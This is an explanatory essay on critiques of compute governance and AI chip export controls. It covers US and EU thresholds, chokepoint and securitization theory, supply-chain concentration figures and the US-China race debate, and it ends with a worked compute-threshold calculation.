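# Critiques of Compute Governance and Export Controls in AI Policy

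## What compute controls are and why governments chose them

Compute governance is the use of computing power as a tool of artificial intelligence (AI) policy. "Compute" means the computing power that trains or runs an AI system, and also the chips that supply it. Governments pay for compute, measure it and decide who may buy it. The United States has gone furthest in restricting it. Since 2022 it has limited sales of advanced chips to China, required companies to report very large training runs, and most recently put conditions on data centers abroad that rent chips to Chinese customers. The European Union uses a compute threshold to identify AI models that carry extra legal duties. Critics doubt that compute measures what matters and that restricting access to it works. They also worry about who gains when a government grants permission to use it.

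### Training, inference and the chips behind them

Today's AI models are neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers (its parameters, or weights) and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. In training, computers run enormous amounts of text or other data through the network and repeatedly make small adjustments to the numbers until its predictions are good. Using the trained network, for example to generate a chatbot's reply, is called inference.

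Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a real training run gets about 30 percent of that maximum. At that rate, one H100 would take more than ten thousand years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a US reporting requirement introduced in 2023. Twenty thousand H100s would take about six and a half months. Amazon had announced a cluster of that size by early 2024, and the paper calculates that it would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

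Running a model takes much less compute than training one. Training a leading model requires an industrial-scale facility, but one copy may need only a few dozen chips to run, so a thief or a hobbyist with the weights can run it on modest equipment. Much of the argument over compute controls depends on this difference. Running models, known as inference, still uses most of the world's AI compute in total because popular services run so many copies. Nvidia has estimated inference's share at 80 to 90 percent, and Amazon's cloud business has estimated it at 90 percent.

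Chips reach an AI company through a chain of specialized firms. A designer, usually Nvidia, draws up the circuits, and a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, prints them onto silicon. To make the most advanced chips, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet printing machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. The finished chips go into servers in data centers, which can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Google and Meta own their data centers, while most other AI developers rent chips remotely from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Sastry and colleagues report that Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-center AI chips, and that in 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of contract manufacturing at the most advanced sizes, with Samsung holding the rest.

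### The case for governing compute

The argument for regulating chips starts from the idea that AI is built from data, algorithms and computing power. Ben Buchanan, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gave these three inputs their usual name, the AI triad, in CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*. He writes, "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text generator. The engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They wrote an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable parameters that learned to predict the next word, and ran it on high-performance computers for days.

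A government that wants to influence AI could in principle regulate any part of the triad, or the people who combine its parts. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best target, for two reasons.

One reason governments chose to control compute is that it strongly affects how well an AI model performs. The compute used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Better chips explain only a small part of this growth, since the computation that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years. The rest came from companies spending more on larger clusters because doing so produced better models. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's score on its training task improves predictably as compute, data and model size grow. These laws are less reliable for predicting particular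 abilities, such as arithmetic or writing malicious code, which can improve suddenly, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge.

The other ground is practical. Compute has four properties that the rest of the triad mostly lacks.

It is detectable, because a building that draws tens of megawatts is hard to hide. (A determined government might put one underground. And an inspector who finds a data center still does not know whether it is training an AI model or hosting somebody's payroll.)

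Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two users also cannot use the same computing capacity at the same time. Data and algorithms are different because once a researcher publishes a paper or dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

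Officials can also measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable measure for talent, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control where engineers work and what they think about.

Finally, few firms make the chips, so a rule that binds a handful of companies in a handful of countries reaches nearly all of the supply. This concentration supports the other three properties, but it is the most contingent of the four because it depends on market shares, which Sastry and colleagues write could change. Excludability also has a weakness, since the owner of a data center can shut out a customer only if the owner knows who the customer is and has a reason to refuse the money.

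Most regulation leaves the making of a product fairly free and punishes harmful sales or uses. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for governments to intervene before the most capable AI models are built. First, once someone has leaked or stolen a model, regulators cannot expect to find every copy, because a copy runs on so little hardware. Second, the harm may not depend on how much a model is used. A single session that produced a workable design for a new pathogen would be enough, because the design could then spread without further use of the model. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for controlling inputs, since it covers the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

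The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. Sastry and colleagues accept this limit and advise governments to reserve compute controls for such risks. Fraud, bias and ordinary product failures require other laws.

They describe three ways a government could use its control over compute. It could learn more about who is using compute, for instance by having cloud companies report customers who rent very large amounts. It could direct compute to universities or to work on defenses. And it could enforce rules by cutting off developers who break them, or by fitting chips with locks that open only when several parties sign. The enforcement ideas were the least developed. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) discuss chips that could connect to only a small number of others, which would hamper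 large training runs but leave small uses alone. They add that no such chips existed.

### What its proponents concede

Several of the objections that critics press hardest first appeared in the proposal itself. Computation is now part of people's medical, political and private lives, so any scheme that shows a government who is computing what can expose personal information. It can also expose trade secrets. If a regulator collects the details of every large training run, its records become a target for spies.

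Sastry and colleagues bluntly acknowledge that compute governance could concentrate power. Central authority over large stocks of compute is authority over an increasingly important economic and political resource. Companies may try to use that authority for their own ends (regulatory capture), a state may use it to suppress dissent, and an intruder might learn to trigger a remote "kill switch" in a chip. Their guardrails do not remove the tension between two of their claims, that control over computation is at present fairly widely distributed and that compute is governable because so few firms make and host the advanced chips. Both can be true, since AI chips made up only roughly one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. But control over AI chips is already concentrated in those firms, and regulation would add the state as a second center of power.

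Their main protection is scope. They want governments to leave consumer devices and small-scale computing alone, to collect as little information as possible, to review every threshold and list at least once a year, and to provide for judicial review and public reporting. In support they observe that renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations would have cost no less than $100 million in early 2024, which no individual or university laboratory could pay. (Their own inputs, with an H100 at $5.60 an hour, imply about $520 million. A hundred million is closer to the cost of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that they give for GPT-4.)

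They also concede that compute controls may weaken over time, because each year a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of ability, and that the controls never suited small specialized systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than any human expert, used fewer than 10²³ operations.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a paper summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a company that compute controls would affect and might favor. They call suspicion about this "healthy". They also write that "some things are better ungoverned", a statement critics could use unchanged.

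### Four tools

Four kinds of rule put these ideas into practice, and they work on different objects.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which the law presumes that a model needs extra scrutiny. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

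A chip export control requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain chips to certain countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system in the United States. It ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic performs about 990 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 990 times 16, or about 15,800.

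Ordinary export controls apply to the physical chip, so they don't cover a Chinese company that rents American chips in a Malaysian data center. Remote-access licenses are meant for such cases. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by lawyers at Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that requires a supplier to get a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

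Controls on models apply to the finished product, either its weights or its use. The AI Diffusion Rule, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), combined worldwide chip licensing with a control on exporting the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, explaining in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

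The American measures that matter most for the debate run as follows.

| Date | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| October 7, 2022 | BIS releases broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden issues Executive Order 14110 |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS abandons the AI Diffusion Rule |
| December 8, 2025 | President Trump approves sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China |
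| June 2026 | The US government issues a directive on AI models |
| November 19, 2026 | The BIS rule on remote access takes effect |

The controls have loosened at times as well as tightened. The president allowed approved Chinese buyers to purchase the H200, which was "not Nvidia's most advanced product" (Fortune, 2025) but belonged to a class of chips for which BIS had until then presumed that it would refuse licenses. Eleven months later, his administration closed off much of the rental market abroad.

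### Containment and its two kinds of defender

Critics often call these tools "containment", meaning policy that tries to limit AI risk, or a rival's power, by denying access to chips, compute or models. The term fits export bans exactly but fits reporting thresholds less well, because a developer that must tell the government about a training run can still carry it out. A reporting duty could plausibly become a requirement to get permission, and Sastry and colleagues treat that kind of licensing as a prominent proposal. Still, arguments against denying access don't necessarily apply to disclosure requirements.

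The word also covers two groups of defenders who want different things. One group fears catastrophe from a model that helps someone make a pathogen or that pursues goals its makers never intended, and they care little whether the model comes from California or Hangzhou. Many of their proposals, such as an international registry of AI chips or joint control over the riskiest training runs, need rivals to cooperate.

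Other supporters of compute controls fear China. In an early version of their case, Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan argued that China did well in data and algorithms, that policymakers were neglecting compute, and that advanced compute was "a powerful point of leverage between nations". The export rules mainly reflect this second concern. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), says the rules are meant to keep an American edge in the contest for predominance in AI.

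The terms of the H200 decision show how much the aim of staying ahead of China can differ from the aim of preventing catastrophe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that American customers will not have to wait for chips, that shipments to China will not exceed half of American volume, and that the buyer will screen its remote users. These conditions are sensible for staying ahead of China, but they do not address whether the models trained on those chips are safe, which would be the first concern of someone worried about catastrophe.

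The aims can also conflict. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting China off strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. Defenders of the controls who want an American lead might still be satisfied if China were delayed by some years. But a separate Chinese supply chain would make it much harder to verify an eventual agreement with China by counting chips, which other defenders hope to do.

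## What containment assumes about states, markets and power

Defenders of compute controls, whether they fear catastrophe or China, rely on five main assumptions about how states and markets behave. No single policy tool depends on all five. The EU's compute threshold, for instance, would make as much sense if the United States had no lead in AI.

| Assumption | Policy that depends on it most | What would count against it |
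| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply chokepoints will last | Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Rivals get equivalent chips from suppliers that Washington and its allies cannot direct |
| An American lead makes the world safer | Denying chips and rented compute to China | The lead closes within months, or the leader spends it on speed instead of caution |
| Governments will use the controls for their stated purpose | Licenses that officials grant or refuse case by case | Officials trade licenses for unrelated gains |
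| Rivals cannot be persuaded to cooperate | Denial without negotiation | China accepts limits that others can check, and keeps to them |
| Private ownership of AI infrastructure can be taken as given | Thresholds, customer reporting and licenses, which all regulate companies' own machines | Public or shared ownership proves as safe and leaves power less concentrated |

### How dependence becomes power

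The theory behind chokepoints dates back at least to the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which explained how a government could use peaceful trade to dominate its partners.

Two countries that gain from trading with each other both lose if the trade stops, but rarely equally. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbor, and those goods make up 2 percent of the neighbor's imports. The neighbor can credibly threaten to stop buying because it would lose little, while the small country would have to find new buyers for half its exports and could do little harm by retaliating. Power therefore comes from the difference in the two countries' dependence, which is determined by how hard each would find it to replace the other. A large state that understands this can steer its trade toward smaller partners and exploit their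 dependence later.

Hirschman called this the influence effect of trade. He distinguished it from the supply effect, by which imports make a country richer and better armed. Chip controls can target either effect, but the two aims conflict. A ban reduces the supply effect by denying China an input. Buchanan's early argument for the controls was that chips could be used as leverage, which relies on the influence effect and requires that China still have something to lose. Once a government has cut off the chips, it can only offer to resume sales.

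Ernest Liu of Princeton and the Harvard economist David Yang have tested Hirschman's predictions on modern trade data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025). In their model, a government that expects pressure from an adversary has a reason to reduce its dependence beforehand, especially on goods that are hard to replace. A state that displays its leverage therefore gives its target a reason to become less dependent on it.

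But American power over chips doesn't come mainly from bilateral trade. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, many of its renewed sanctions applied to foreign companies, including some with no American presence. The sanctions hurt because so much of the world's finance runs through American institutions. Farrell and Newman (2019) built a theory around cases like this in *Weaponized Interdependence*.

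They describe the world economy as a set of networks in which some members, the hubs, have far more connections than others. Newcomers tend to connect to members that already have many connections. A service also becomes more useful as more people join it, and firms at the center learn more than firms at the edge. To displace a hub, a challenger has to persuade many users to leave at the same time. Companies build these networks for profit, but the networks also give leverage to a government with authority over a hub.

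A government can use a network hub against other states in two ways. Farrell and Newman call the power to cut others off the chokepoint effect, and the power to watch what passes through the hub the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let the government use it. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had enough of both to observe and exclude. On the internet, the United States could obtain information from American companies but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut other states off.

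A chip export license uses the chokepoint effect, and a rule that makes cloud companies identify their large customers uses the panopticon effect. Using one can weaken the other. A Chinese laboratory that rents American chips is visible to the company that rents them out, and so potentially to the US government. If the laboratory moves to Chinese chips in a Chinese data center, it is no longer visible in this way.

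### Where the supply is concentrated

Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their theory, so how far it applies to AI depends on which parts of the supply chain have hubs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration on one scale for most layers of that chain, using figures current as of July 2026.

The scale is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which antitrust authorities use to judge mergers. (The second name is the same Hirschman, who introduced the sum of squared shares in 1945.) To compute it, take each supplier's percentage share of a market, square it, and add the squares:

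HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of four equal firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

Akimitsu took mineral output from the US Geological Survey, and cloud revenue and several chip figures from market trackers. The model data came from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Where a source grouped small suppliers together, Akimitsu counted them in the market's total but left their squared market shares out of the score, so those scores are minimums.

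| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three largest firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three largest firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
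| Extreme ultraviolet printing machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | not available |
| Most advanced chip manufacturing | 92% (Taiwan) | not available |

The market for AI models has the equivalent of nearly nine equal competitors, while advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic into a working AI chip, has the equivalent of little more than one. Akimitsu had too little data to score accelerators, the chips that do most AI computation, but a firm with an 86 percent market share alone adds about 7,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration. Electricity has no score either, because the problem there is delay, and a new American generator typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

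The high scores are more reliable than the low ones. ASML is the only maker of its machines. The model figure covers one routing service, which leaves out people who use a company's own app, and the cloud figure measures revenue rather than computing capacity. Akimitsu labels both as proxies. If most people use one or two companies' apps, the model market's true concentration could be much higher than 1,150.

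Frontier model development is also much more concentrated by country than by developer. Companies compete quite freely, but China and the United States dominate the field. By developer, the index was only about 490 in 2025. By nationality, Akimitsu puts it at about 5,539 for 2026, but that figure is based on just 23 models released by July. The fuller 2025 sample of 164 models, 48 percent of them Chinese and 41 percent American, implies an index of about 4,000.

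A few licenses can cover nearly the whole supply of advanced chips because the market is concentrated, and critics object to that concentration. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. Compute controls could reinforce this cycle, because a government that enforces its rules through a dominant supplier has some reason to keep that supplier dominant.

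Antitrust law offers little help at the most concentrated layers of the chip supply chain, which are mostly abroad. An American merger review cannot create a second ASML or break up China's gallium industry. In Akimitsu's view, that leaves export controls and industrial policy.

### How long a chokepoint lasts

Chip export controls depend on the chokepoints. Belfield, who defends the controls in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), compares AI training with uranium enrichment and argues that a non-proliferation regime could govern advanced chips because they are rare, costly and hard to stockpile. Belfield accepts that such a regime encourages smuggling, algorithms that need less compute, and domestically made chips, all of which the theory of trade dependence predicts.

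Farrell and Newman treat hubs as less permanent than some people who use their theory do. They write that networks resist disruption over the short to medium term but may change over a longer one. The liberal scholars they argue against, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected the imbalances to shrink as new connections filled the gaps. For chips, the disagreement is mainly about how many years replacement takes.

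*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists factors that matter besides market share: the cost of switching, the time needed to approve a new supplier, the size of inventories and the time needed to build a factory. Switching even to a comparable chip may require the buyer to rewrite software and retrain engineers. The United States leads in design and software but relies on Asian factories, memory and packaging, which the paper describes as "asymmetric interdependence, not complete autonomy".

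Minerals are the clearest evidence that people build chokepoints and could therefore build alternatives. China holds 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the world's graphite. It holds about 1 percent of cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt. For every mineral with reserve figures, Akimitsu found that concentration was lowest for reserves and highest at the most processed stage with data. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced gallium until cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

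China also controls some of the chokepoints in chip production, including the supply of minerals such as gallium. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise would barely matter to chipmakers, but a complete cutoff could stop production. China began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

This shows that high concentration today is weak evidence of high concentration in ten years, but not that China can soon replace ASML. Refining a metal that other countries used to refine is much easier than reproducing a machine that only one company has ever made. The ten-year horizon matters because some supporters of the controls now accept that a clear American advantage could take a decade to appear, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from mid-2025. If so, the chokepoint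 has to last at least that long for the policy to work.

Containment must also remain politically viable. ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese, so the United States must either secure other governments' cooperation or apply its own law extraterritorially. Belfield attributes allied participation to shared concern about China's capabilities and to alliance politics. The Cairo Review describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants who still resist parts of the rules.

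Even if chip manufacturing remained a chokepoint, officials would still need to know where chips go after sale. Export controls assume that officials can verify the final user, detect shipments through third countries and stop equivalent access through the cloud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls do not give officials any of these abilities.

### The case for an American lead

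Denying chips to China helps keep the United States ahead, and many supporters think that lead makes everyone safer. The history in The Cairo Review helps explain how a proposal about dangerous technology became linked to that belief.

In this account, the idea of compute as a chokepoint first became popular among people working on AI safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote early papers on the strategic effects of open AI development, and in 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark helped write a report on malicious uses of AI that treated compute as a key factor. They worried about misuse in general, but around 2021 and 2022 the focus narrowed to China, seen as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is roughly a system with the full range of human abilities.

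CSET was an early source of this focus. One of its major funders was Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the effective altruism movement, which gives heavy weight to existential risks. Former CSET officials then took posts in the White House and the Commerce Department. Meanwhile, the term "choke point technologies" spread among Washington policymakers, mainly through Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In the fall of 2022, shortly before the October controls, he gave a speech that tied advanced computing to national security.

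The history is useful but doesn't show that the policy was wrong. Many good policies have come from small networks of like-minded people with a shared funder. The history also includes Bostrom's judgment that a small group was more likely to gain a large advantage through an algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power. That judgment gives little support to a policy built on chips.

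In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave one of the fullest defenses of a lead in AI. He proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips. Under his plan, the coalition would gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, and isolated adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same terms. The Cairo essay cites his 2017 warning that an AI race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

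The essay's main objection is that the side that is behind may act before its rival reaches AGI. Its officials have a reason to do so if they believe that the first country to get there will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They might attack data centers, or Beijing might move against Taiwan because of TSMC's factories there. A government that thinks the other is about to win has this reason to act even if it is mistaken.

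Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that any lead lasts long enough to matter. Figures published in 2025 show that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Abiri is arguing against the belief that countries should drop safety rules to win the race, which many supporters of chip controls also reject. But those supporters, too, assume that a lead can last. The figures don't rule this out, because a country can match its rival's test scores and still lack the chips to serve as many users or run as many AI agents.

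A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for safety. A company six months ahead could use that time for extra testing, but it could equally conclude that it can win outright by going faster. Chip controls don't determine which it does.

### Stated purposes and emergency powers

Licensing systems let officials decide what to approve, so they assume officials will follow the law's purpose. Securitization theory, developed in political science by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in the Copenhagen School, explains how that purpose can expand.

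In securitization theory, a political actor declares that something threatens the survival of something people value, usually the nation, then argues that the danger is too urgent for normal procedures and asks for exceptional powers. Securitization succeeds only if an audience, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a success, and adds that people accept something as a threat more easily when they have no direct experience of it.

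Securitization theory explains why exceptional powers are hard to challenge once people have accepted that there is an emergency. That would be a problem even if the emergency were real. The theory does not imply that the threat is false, since a government could also securitize a real threat, such as an asteroid.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this pattern in 25 texts from US agencies, technical organizations and the press. They distinguished threat language, which names an enemy and calls for urgent action, from risk language, which describes possible harms and calls for precautions. They tagged themes in the texts and counted how often the tags occurred together. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times, while "regulation" appeared with "adversary" once and with "risk" 66 times. President Biden's 2023 executive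 order, which contained the reporting threshold, mostly used risk language.

This fits the difference between a reporting duty and an export ban quite well. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks allows more lasting and cooperative policy than naming enemies. Their counts from 25 texts cannot establish this, because they measure only how people talked, not what happened as a result.

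China's leaders have also presented AI as a security matter. Zeng (2021) found in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government did so to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This finding is a problem for critics who blame the US-China contest over AI entirely on American rhetoric.

Vague definitions of danger make it harder to tell whether a government has kept to its purpose. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the AI Diffusion Rule rested on a fear of "weaponization" that officials implied more than they specified. With no definite harm to measure, restricting compute gradually became the aim instead of the means. An outsider could judge whether refusing a particular license served a purpose like "prevent help with biological weapons" much more easily than whether it served "national security".

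### Whether rivals can cooperate

Denying chips to China indefinitely makes the most sense if China would never accept limits on dangerous AI, or would cheat on them. Not all supporters believe this. Amodei's plan ends with adversaries accepting a bargain, though they would do so from a position of weakness, and Belfield wants international agreements modeled on nuclear agreements.

The Cairo Review essay disputes the pessimistic view by pointing to past agreements between Washington and Beijing on nuclear testing and proliferation. It also mentions a Chinese network of AI safety organizations that debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The essay proposes direct talks on AGI, looser controls on inference chips, and seats for Chinese companies in industry safety groups.

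The essay's evidence is mixed. When AI researchers met in Singapore in 2025 to agree on safety research priorities, Chinese academics came, but no leading Chinese AI developer did. The essay concedes that the Chinese government's position was unclear, and adds that American blacklists had made it harder for some Chinese organizations to attend such meetings. That is a fair point, but the blacklists cannot explain every absence.

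The assumption is hard to test because acting on it changes the evidence. A government that expects cheating restricts trade and withholds information, its rival responds in kind, and each side then has more reason to be suspicious. A serious offer of an agreement with inspections would reveal more, and several such agreements have been proposed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that technical organizations tended to describe AI as a danger to all humanity, which leaves room for such an offer in a way that describing China as the danger does not.

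### Who owns the machines

Reporting thresholds and chip licenses regulate companies that own data centers or sell the chips inside them, but leave ownership unchanged. Most defenders assume this arrangement without arguing for it. Belfield is a partial exception, since one of the four institutions he proposes is an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would develop AI.

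The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the story of an "arms race" with China protects these companies. In its view, the story attracts government money, makes calls for accountability sound harmful to the nation, and lets companies present themselves as too strategically important to fail. The institute writes that since the mid-2010s, industry has used the race to argue against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a general bill on AI accountability.

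More recently, the arms race story has become a reason for active government help. The institute includes subsidies, public investment and export controls in what it calls the "AI arms race 2.0", which began under President Biden and grew under President Trump. OpenAI has argued that national security requires a broad right to train on copyrighted work. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that AI laboratories invite the regulation they want and deflect the kind they don't by warning about China's progress instead of AI progress itself.

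Export controls fit the institute's argument less well, as it acknowledges. Nvidia and Oracle objected because they lost foreign customers under the rules. Nvidia responded by promoting "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should have its own AI infrastructure, which would require a lot of chips. The controls can help American model developers by holding back Chinese competitors, while hurting the companies that supply both. So a story that serves the industry in a dispute over privacy law can still divide it over chip controls. When a company has an interest in a claim, that is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

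*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) argues that states competing for power often gain more by relying on strong companies than by restraining them, which could explain why governments leave the owners in place. This is a general argument from political economy, not a finding about compute policy, but it is consistent with the chokepoint theory, in which the American government can use the hubs without owning them.

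Defenders can reasonably reply that if AI could help someone cause a catastrophe, somebody must be able to stop that use, and whoever can stop it will have power. That power would still exist if governments didn't hold it. A chip company can already decide which customers to supply first, and a cloud company can set its own terms. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that most countries outside the United States and China depend on foreign companies' commercial decisions as well as foreign governments' rules.

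Abiri supports this reply by arguing that the push to deregulate AI persists because it suits companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story. So even if critics show that compute controls benefit powerful people, having no controls does too.

The reply shows that a dangerous technology needs a controller, but not who the controller should be. A public regulator with a narrow mandate and court oversight would meet that need, as would an international body or a jointly owned facility. But the same argument also allows undesirable arrangements, such as an official with broad discretion and a friendly monopolist.

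## How compute thresholds work and what they fail to measure

Regulators overseeing dangerous AI must first choose which models to examine, because developers release far more than anyone could review. A compute threshold selects models trained with more than a set number of operations. The number of operations is fairly easy to find, but governments worry about what a model can do, which this number doesn't measure.

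### From training run to legal duty

A developer can count operations in two ways, and the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued for the AI Act provide for both.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a language model took 370,000 H100 hours to train. The Commission puts the total at 6.5 × 10²³ operations, which implies that the chips ran at about half their top speed. At the 30 percent that Sastry and colleagues assume for real training runs, the same hours would give 4 × 10²³.

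The architecture method needs no hardware records. It uses an approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For each parameter and token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of six. For another of the Commission's examples, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches the Commission's figure.

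Regulators also have to decide which operations count. The AI Act counts everything that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and generating artificial training data. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose counting only pre-training, the main run on a very large body of text. They write that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the computation, and that many companies fine-tune the same model, so each would have to measure the computation again. Their argument is weaker now because developers of reasoning models use much more computation after pre-training.

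Once a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the EU AI Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* still has that figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to provoke harmful behavior), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model's capabilities don't justify the systemic-risk label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users.

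The American threshold is ten times higher. President Trump revoked the federal version, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same number.

| Rule | Line | Main duties above it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
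| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, including later fine-tuning | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | In force |

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put a few others above that level, such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. No developer had reported reaching 10²⁶. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ therefore fell among the most advanced models of the time, while the American threshold of 10²⁶ was above all of them and could apply only to later models.

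### What crossing the line changes

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

It falls just below the EU's threshold. If the developer uses 20 trillion tokens instead, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, and all the systemic-risk duties apply.

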